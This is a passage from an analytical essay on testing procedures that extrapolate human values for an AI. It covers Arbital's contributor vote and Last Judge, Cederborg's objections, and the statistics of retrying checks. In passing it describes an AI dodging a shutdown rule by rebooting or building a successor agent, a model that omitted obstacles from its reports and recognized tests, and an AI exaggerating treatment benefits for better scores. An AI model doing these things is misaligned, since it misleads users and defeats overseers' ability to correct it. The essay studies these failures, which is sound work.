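Accurate predictions about Fred don't show what he should want, though. If a gifted storyteller once talked him into a bad bargain, an accurate model would predict that too. The persuasive procedure could pass every such test, because its stories are true and it correctly predicts that they will change his mind.

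Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that such tests have a limit. Evaluators could score advice about education by its effect on earnings, personal autonomy or civic cohesion. If people disagree about the goal, choosing among these is a value trade-off that the minimum standard doesn't settle. Similarly, Fred's designers can check whether selling the orchard would pay off his sister's debts, but they can't look up whether her debts matter more than his promise.

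Scoring by results could also reward dishonesty. Patients who are overconfident about a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so an AI graded only on recovery could learn to exaggerate the treatment's benefits. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint that the AI may not trade away for better results. A test that measured only how well off Fred ends up could likewise favor a procedure that deceives him for his own good.

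Designers could add moral questions that almost nobody finds hard. If all ten variants leave Fred in favor of torturing people for fun, nearly everyone would agree that something has gone wrong. This extends the test to questions of value, but only easy ones, and Fred's question about promises to the dead is not easy. The answers also depend on who supplies them. Many Americans in 1800 would have concluded that a procedure was broken if it led Fred to approve of interracial marriage.

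### A vote by the contributors' extrapolation

Arbital describes a way to have one extrapolation judge another. It responds to a worry about people. Suppose 90 percent of humankind would, under any reasonable extrapolation, endorse a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. Those who built the AI would then see it carry out something they find abhorrent. Arbital proposes the following process:

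1. Extrapolate everyone on Earth as if nobody were going to check the result. If any extrapolated people worry about the check, delete the worry, so that the check can't influence what they want.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and let them vote yes or no on everyone's extrapolation. If they vote yes, act on it.
3. If they vote no, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out whatever parts of people's extrapolated decision-making would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they held unchecked power. The contributors then vote on this fallback.
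4. If they vote no again, shut down safely and let people decide what to do next.

The contributors can't amend anything. They only judge whether the result is too horrible to allow, so the process also removes from their extrapolation any thought that the fallback might suit them better. They can therefore only choose among everyone's extrapolation, the fallback and a shutdown. Arbital also describes the fallback as having some poetic justice, because people who would act unilaterally if they could can't fairly complain when others unilaterally leave out that part of them.

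The vote can catch an outcome that most of humankind would want and the contributors would abhor. But Arbital's example assumes that the extrapolation works properly. If it doesn't, the same fault may affect the contributors. Suppose Fred gave money to the project. The procedure chooses the arguments it shows him by how far they move him, as it does for everyone else. Idealized Fred then looks at a world of thoroughly persuaded people, thinks they have learned a great deal, and votes yes. The fallback wouldn't help, because it changes which parts of people count but not the rule for choosing arguments.

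A made-up example shows how uneven the protection is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that most people want something terrible, a 10 percent chance that the procedure persuades people when it should inform them, and an 80 percent chance that neither problem exists. The contributors vote yes 10 percent of the time in the first situation and 95 percent in the other two. After a yes vote, the chance that most people want something terrible falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, but the chance that the procedure is persuading people rises slightly, to 11 percent.

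Designers could extrapolate the contributors' values with a different procedure. That would help against persuasion if the second procedure chose arguments differently, but both procedures might still rest on an assumption that nobody on the team had questioned.

### The Last Judge

The Last Judge, who can only accept or reject the outcome before launch, is a living person, so the designers don't have to trust any extrapolation of the judge.

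A human judge who can say no before anything irreversible happens would help a failed extrapolation fail safely, which Yudkowsky wants. But he also expects even a good future to horrify us, which gives him reason to fear that the judge would reject a good future.

Arbital's ancient Greeks must choose whether to look at the result of their extrapolation. If they look and find no glorious deaths in combat, they may be tempted to override the result, which would defeat the purpose of extrapolating. If they refuse to look in order to avoid that temptation, their design might behave in some way they didn't foresee once a superintelligence runs it, and their world might be turned into paperclips. Looking makes the project safer, but it also gives the people who look a chance to take control of the future.

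The yes-or-no rule is a compromise. Arbital suggests that if the judge says no, the programmers should learn nothing else, and illustrates this with a volunteer in a room full of explosives that go off when the answer is no. Programmers who heard what the judge disliked could otherwise adjust the design until the future suited them.

A narrow veto can still do harm by blocking sound extrapolations. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the Greeks' extrapolation is grossly broken, and that a Greek judge always rejects a broken one but also rejects 90 percent of sound ones. Without the judge, they launch a disaster 20 percent of the time. With the judge, they never launch a disaster, but they launch nothing 92 percent of the time. If we count losses relative to a good launch, the judge is worth having only when a disaster is more than 4.6 times as bad as launching nothing. A paperclip disaster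 easily meets that condition. A judge who could distinguish an unfamiliar future from a ruined one would reject far fewer sound extrapolations, and writing down beforehand what would justify a rejection might help.

Looking is also dangerous for the judge. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that hijack the mind of anyone who examines it. Fred's case has a milder version of this risk. If the judge could talk to idealized Fred, Fred might persuade him with the same stories that changed Fred's own mind. Designers could reduce this risk by telling the judge what happens to the orchard and the family but leaving out idealized Fred's reasons.

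A Last Judge could catch a gross error in all ten variants, such as a plan to replace Fred with a potted plant. The orchard case is harder because the judge would see only the outcome, in which Fred has sold the land, his sister's family is out of debt and everyone is content. Today's Fred would probably say no because the sale breaks his promise, but he might also reject a sound extrapolation, as the Greeks did. A neighbor with no strong views about the dead would probably say yes. The designers couldn't learn from either answer how the procedure chose its stories.

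### Cederborg's objection

A veto can stop a bad launch, but it doesn't identify good goals for an AI. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that designers who have a Last Judge still urgently need to work out what those goals are. He compares the veto to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes every crash harmless.

Some of his reasons are practical. The off switch might fail. People who are certain that their goal is right might remove it. If it kept triggering, careful people in a race with a dangerous rival might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it was faulty and disable it. Even a switch that works could do harm. By blocking botched versions of a terrible goal, it could help the designers achieve that goal exactly as they specified it.

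In Cederborg's longer argument, the judge is an extrapolated person. The designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is. Their procedure picks out something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve, and makes it highly intelligent. This being fully understands the mistake. But it also knows that it didn't come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable vetoing a project that humans began, and it approves the launch. Steve doesn't object because he hasn't noticed the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object because its goal comes from the mistaken definitions.

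Cederborg shows that requiring the idealized judge to approve of the procedure that produced him can backfire. If the judge's procedure and the AI's goal rest on the same false assumption, a judge who saw the problem would want to stop the launch. But he would also disapprove of his own procedure, so he would fail the requirement, and the designers would end up with a judge who doesn't see the problem. The requirement also favors a character Cederborg calls Dave, who approves of a procedure if and only if it produces Dave. If every reasonable extrapolation of Steve would reject procedures that favor such minds, the requirement rules out all of those extrapolations, and Dave may end up representing Steve.

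The Last Judge in Arbital's version is a living human, so one could reply that none of this applies. Cederborg partly anticipates this reply, saying that giving the real Steve a veto as well wouldn't help, because Steve doesn't understand what is wrong with the goal. Cederborg also doubts that any human understands extrapolation well enough for their approval of a procedure to mean much. His argument is convincing about judging a design but less so about judging an outcome, because Steve doesn't need a theory of extrapolation to reject a future in which an AI torments him, as long as someone shows it to him truthfully. He would need much more understanding to notice that the AI had quietly changed what he cares about.

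Yudkowsky has accepted a different objection from Cederborg, which shows how a bad goal can go unnoticed. It concerns a proposal to combine people's wishes through bargaining, with one person picked at random as dictator if they reach no deal. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. For the other 99 percent, the random draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating the hell. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He writes that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

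A Last Judge who saw the resulting future would very likely veto it, and the veto could save everyone. But the AI would have worked as its designers intended, so they would still have to find out what was wrong with their intentions.

### Trusting somebody's present judgment

Each of these checks gets its outside information from someone's judgment today. The designers who plant stories about indoor promises have to be sure that being indoors makes no difference to a promise. Evaluators choose which results count as success, and the Last Judge decides what is too awful to allow. The contributors' vote also depends on present judgment, even though the voters are idealized, because the designers have to decide who counts as a contributor and whether to trust the procedure that idealizes them.

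This is still an advantage over asking idealized Fred. His procedure hasn't influenced today's opinions about indoor promises, so it can't have biased them in its own favor. But the checks inherit any errors in today's opinions, including mistakes that nearly everyone makes. People are also most confident in their present judgments where Fred needs the least help. His neighbors are confident that he refused five offers for his father's tools, but they disagree about whether he still owes his father anything.

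## Retrying after a failed check

A check will probably fail at some point. The spread may be so high that the AI stops, or the Last Judge may say no. The designers can then abandon the project, or change the procedure and test it again. If the new version passes, they have to decide how much to trust that pass, given the earlier failure.

### Searching for a coherent answer

Yudkowsky considers a case in which people's extrapolated wishes conflict too much for an AI to act on. The AI must not force them to agree. But the designers may have picked a poor definition of what humankind "wants", and he thinks it is acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition under five conditions:

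1. The search looks only for coherence. Designers who also required a future they liked would be choosing the outcome themselves.
2. It covers only a small number of procedures.
3. It accepts a procedure that is coherent enough and doesn't look for the most coherent one.
4. None of the procedures forces coherence where people have none.
5. A Last Judge looks at the answer and checks that it makes sense.

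A made-up example shows why the second and third conditions matter. Suppose one procedure in 1,000 persuades people so well that its results are more coherent than those of any sound procedure. Trying three procedures gives a 0.3 percent chance of including one of these. Trying 10,000 and keeping the one with the most coherent results will almost certainly select one.

The fourth condition is the hardest to enforce, because coherent wishes look the same whether the procedure found the coherence or created it. The orchard procedure creates it, so a search for coherence would favor that procedure.

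In one search Yudkowsky would accept, the AI extrapolates far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and don't conflict with warnings from their long-distance selves. If that doesn't work, the AI tries a different order of evaluation. If that doesn't work either, it gives up, because humankind doesn't seem to want anything. This rule varies only how far the AI extrapolates and which of two orders it uses. It doesn't try every possible order, and there would be 120 for just five operations.

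Even this search may be larger than it looks. If the AI checked for agreement after every simulated year, it would have 100 chances to find it over fifty years and two orders.

### Three tries

If the programmers or a Last Judge reject the whole result, Yudkowsky says the programmers could extrapolate something else, such as an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. He would allow them "at least three tries" but says they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen.

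His main reason is fairness. Programmers who went through many acceptable solutions until one suited them would be gerrymandering the future. If a choice between two equally likely options counts as one bit of influence, choosing among three gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), and choosing among sixteen gives them 4. He adds that continuing might still be better than letting humanity perish.

He also thinks a failure shows that the programmers set their standards too low, so they should rethink their whole strategy before trying again. This concern is about the quality of their work and would apply even if they didn't want to steer the result.

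### Whether earlier failures count against a pass

Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV. So many failures would suggest that something is badly wrong with how the project defines it. The version that finally passed would probably be "the first answer all of whose remaining flaws were hidden".

The number of tries alone doesn't change how far a pass can be trusted. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes developers with a list of ideas for training an AI. Only 10 percent of the ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals the developers intended. Their test passes 90 percent of aligned AIs and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If they discard each AI that fails and draw another idea at random, the one that finally passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. That chance is the same on the first try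 and the fiftieth, because the developers already know what share of their ideas produce an aligned AI and each draw is independent.

Designers of an idealization procedure wouldn't know how good their ideas were. Suppose their ideas are equally likely to come from a good source or a poor one. The good source yields 60 percent sound procedures, 20 percent with visible flaws and 20 percent with hidden flaws. For the poor source, the figures are 5, 75 and 20 percent. The check catches every visible flaw and no hidden ones, so 80 percent of the good source's procedures pass, compared with 25 percent of the poor source's.

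If *k* procedures fail and the next one passes, the chance that it is sound is

(0.2*ᵏ* × 0.60 + 0.75*ᵏ* × 0.05) / (0.2*ᵏ* × 0.80 + 0.75*ᵏ* × 0.25).

| Failures before the pass | Chance that the source is good | Chance that the procedure is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 62% |
| 1 | 46% | 45% |
| 2 | 19% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 11 | Below 0.1% | 20% |

Arbital's warning is right in this example, where a procedure that passes on the twelfth try has an 80 percent chance of a hidden flaw. But a pass loses most of its value in the early tries. By the third, which Yudkowsky would allow, it is worth less than half as much as on the first. After the sixth, further failures hardly matter, because the designers are already almost certain that their source is poor.

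The warning also depends on procedures with hidden flaws being common compared with sound ones. If only 1 percent of the poor source's procedures had hidden flaws and 94 percent had visible ones, a procedure that passed would be 83 percent likely to be sound, even after a hundred failures. So designers who often have to retry have good reason to look for a check that exposes more kinds of flaw.

Rethinking the whole strategy, as Yudkowsky recommends, means looking for a new source. If the new source were again equally likely to be good or poor, a pass on its first try would justify 62 percent confidence. But a reply to the Alignment Forum post *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* points out that the ideas all come from a community whose members talk to one another, and perhaps from the same few people. A failure is evidence about those people and about how hard the problem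 is, so some of the doubt it raises also applies to the new source.

### Adjusting the procedure until it passes

So far, the designers have thrown away each procedure that failed and drawn a new one. In practice, they would probably keep most of the procedure and change whatever seemed to have caused the failure.

Suppose the designers begin with the fair version of Fred's procedure. It leaves him close to undecided about promises to the dead, with a spread *S* of about 0.5, so the AI stops. The designers notice that many of the arguments barely affect Fred and suspect that this is why the runs don't settle. They change the rule to choose the arguments that move him most. He now drops the belief in almost every run, *S* falls close to 0, and the procedure passes. In responding to the failed check, the designers have replaced a fair procedure with a persuasive one, although nobody intended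 to persuade Fred of anything.

Even when adjustment does no harm of this kind, it makes the measure less informative. In an earlier example, low spread and muddle raised the designers' confidence from 50 to 86 percent because flawed procedures rarely had low readings. If the designers adjust every procedure until its readings are low, sound and flawed procedures all pass, so passing leaves their confidence at 50 percent.

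The Alignment Forum post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". Bob puts up a poster offering to pay the first person who can say it in French. Alice will probably find a French speaker, but Bob may pay the first passerby who looks up the phrase on a phone. Likewise, according to the post, developers who train an AI to pass the alignment test will probably end up with roughly the original 10 percent chance of an aligned one, though the details of training could change this.

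Designers can make agreement between variants a less reliable check in the same way. If a variant with a new store of arguments disagrees with the others, the old store may have a serious gap. If the designers then replaced the new arguments with the old ones, the variants would agree again, but any gap would still be there.

Fixing only the symptom may leave a similar fault behind. Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes an AI that gets around a rule against preventing its own shutdown by arranging to reboot afterward. When its programmers penalize that too, it builds a separate agent to continue its work. When they block one route, the AI's next-best option is likely to be very similar. Fred's procedure can fail in the same way without being intelligent. If the designers replace the vivid stories with plain summaries but still select items by how far they move Fred, he gives up his belief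 more often than he would with summaries of randomly chosen items.

A second attempt can be hard to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which fell short at staying within what users had authorized and at telling them about its work (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that this model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports and showed more signs of recognizing tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than afterward, so a good result is less reassuring.

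### When a repair is legitimate

Designers should be free to fix a fault that a failed check reveals. But philosophers of science have long argued over theories that scientists adjust to fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss, because someone guessing would almost never get 99 right. A procedure that designers have revised until it reproduces Fred's past choices is like the first person's list, because it was made to fit results that were already known.

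But Deborah Mayo argues that some adjustments after the fact are sound. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. Two sets of results supported him and a third didn't. The astronomers discarded the third on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks the evidence of damage justified this, but another philosopher, Robert Hudson, questions how strong that evidence was.

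By this standard, Fred's designers may correct an out-of-date land register after a failed check, because anyone can compare it with the current one without knowing what idealized Fred decided. Their only reason for choosing more moving arguments would be that doing so makes the runs agree.

A good repair can be worth making even if it means a check no longer provides evidence. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that building a desirable property into a design can raise the share of sound designs enough to outweigh this loss. Suppose 40 percent of procedures are sound, and a test for balanced arguments passes 90 percent of sound procedures and 30 percent of flawed ones. A procedure that passes is then 67 percent likely to be sound. If designers instead require balance from the start, every procedure passes and the test provides no evidence. But if the requirement raises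 the share of sound procedures to 75 percent, a procedure is still more likely to be sound than one that passed the test before.

### Precautions and their costs

Designers can write down the variants, their order and the pass marks before the first run. Yudkowsky's rule with two orders of evaluation does part of this by fixing in advance what the AI will try next and when it will give up. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this helps with statistical tests. Analysts who choose all their hypotheses before seeing any results can easily correct for the number they test. For example, if sixteen bad procedures each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 56 percent. Lowering each procedure's chance to 0.3 percent reduces the chance that any of them passes to about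 5 percent.

The drawback is that the designers can't use much of what they learn from a failed check. A pass mark of 0.3 for *S* would reject the fair version of Fred's procedure, and the designers couldn't raise the mark after realizing that honest reflection can leave him undecided. They could agree beforehand to allow factual corrections like the one to the land register, but someone would have to decide which corrections qualify.

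The designers could also keep some checks unused until the end. They might adjust the procedure using spread and muddle, then test it once on a set of Fred's past decisions that they had held back. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) finds evidence for this precaution in competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants can submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Comparing those scores with scores on data used only once often shows that entrants have fitted their models to the quirks of the reused test.

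Dwork and colleagues calculate how quickly a reserved test can become unreliable with reuse. Suppose the test would mislead the designers about any given procedure at most 0.1 percent of the time. If they have learned *k* bits from it, they could have received at most 2*ᵏ* different messages, so that limit rises by a factor of 2*ᵏ*. Three pass-or-fail results raise it to 0.8 percent, and ten raise it above 100 percent, where it guarantees nothing. One of their remedies is a program that reveals as little as possible about the reserved data. If a result holds up on that data, the program only confirms that it does.

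This calculation covers only bad luck in the choice of test data. If none of Fred's reserved decisions involves a persuasive speaker, the test can't expose the orchard procedure, however carefully the designers guard it. Fred has also made a limited number of decisions that could serve as tests, and the designers can't use the ones they reserve to improve their model of him. If the final test fails, they may have to discard years of work and find new test questions before they try again.

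The designers should also report every attempt. In the example with two sources, the successful procedure followed five failures and is 20 percent likely to be sound. Outsiders who hear only about that procedure might assume that it passed on the first try and put the figure at 62 percent. If they know that the designers would have kept drawing new procedures until one passed, but not how many they drew, the right figure is 47.5 percent. Under that policy, either source would eventually have produced a pass, so the pass gives no evidence about which source the designers had.

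A full report requires a rule about what counts as an attempt. Yudkowsky expects programmers to tinker with the initial dynamic for years. A programmer who tries forty settings in an afternoon has made forty attempts, even if they record only the last. Software could log every run that produces a reading on one of the checks. But a log that included idealized Fred's answers would show the designers which changes led to answers they liked, so it should record only the readings and the reason for each change.
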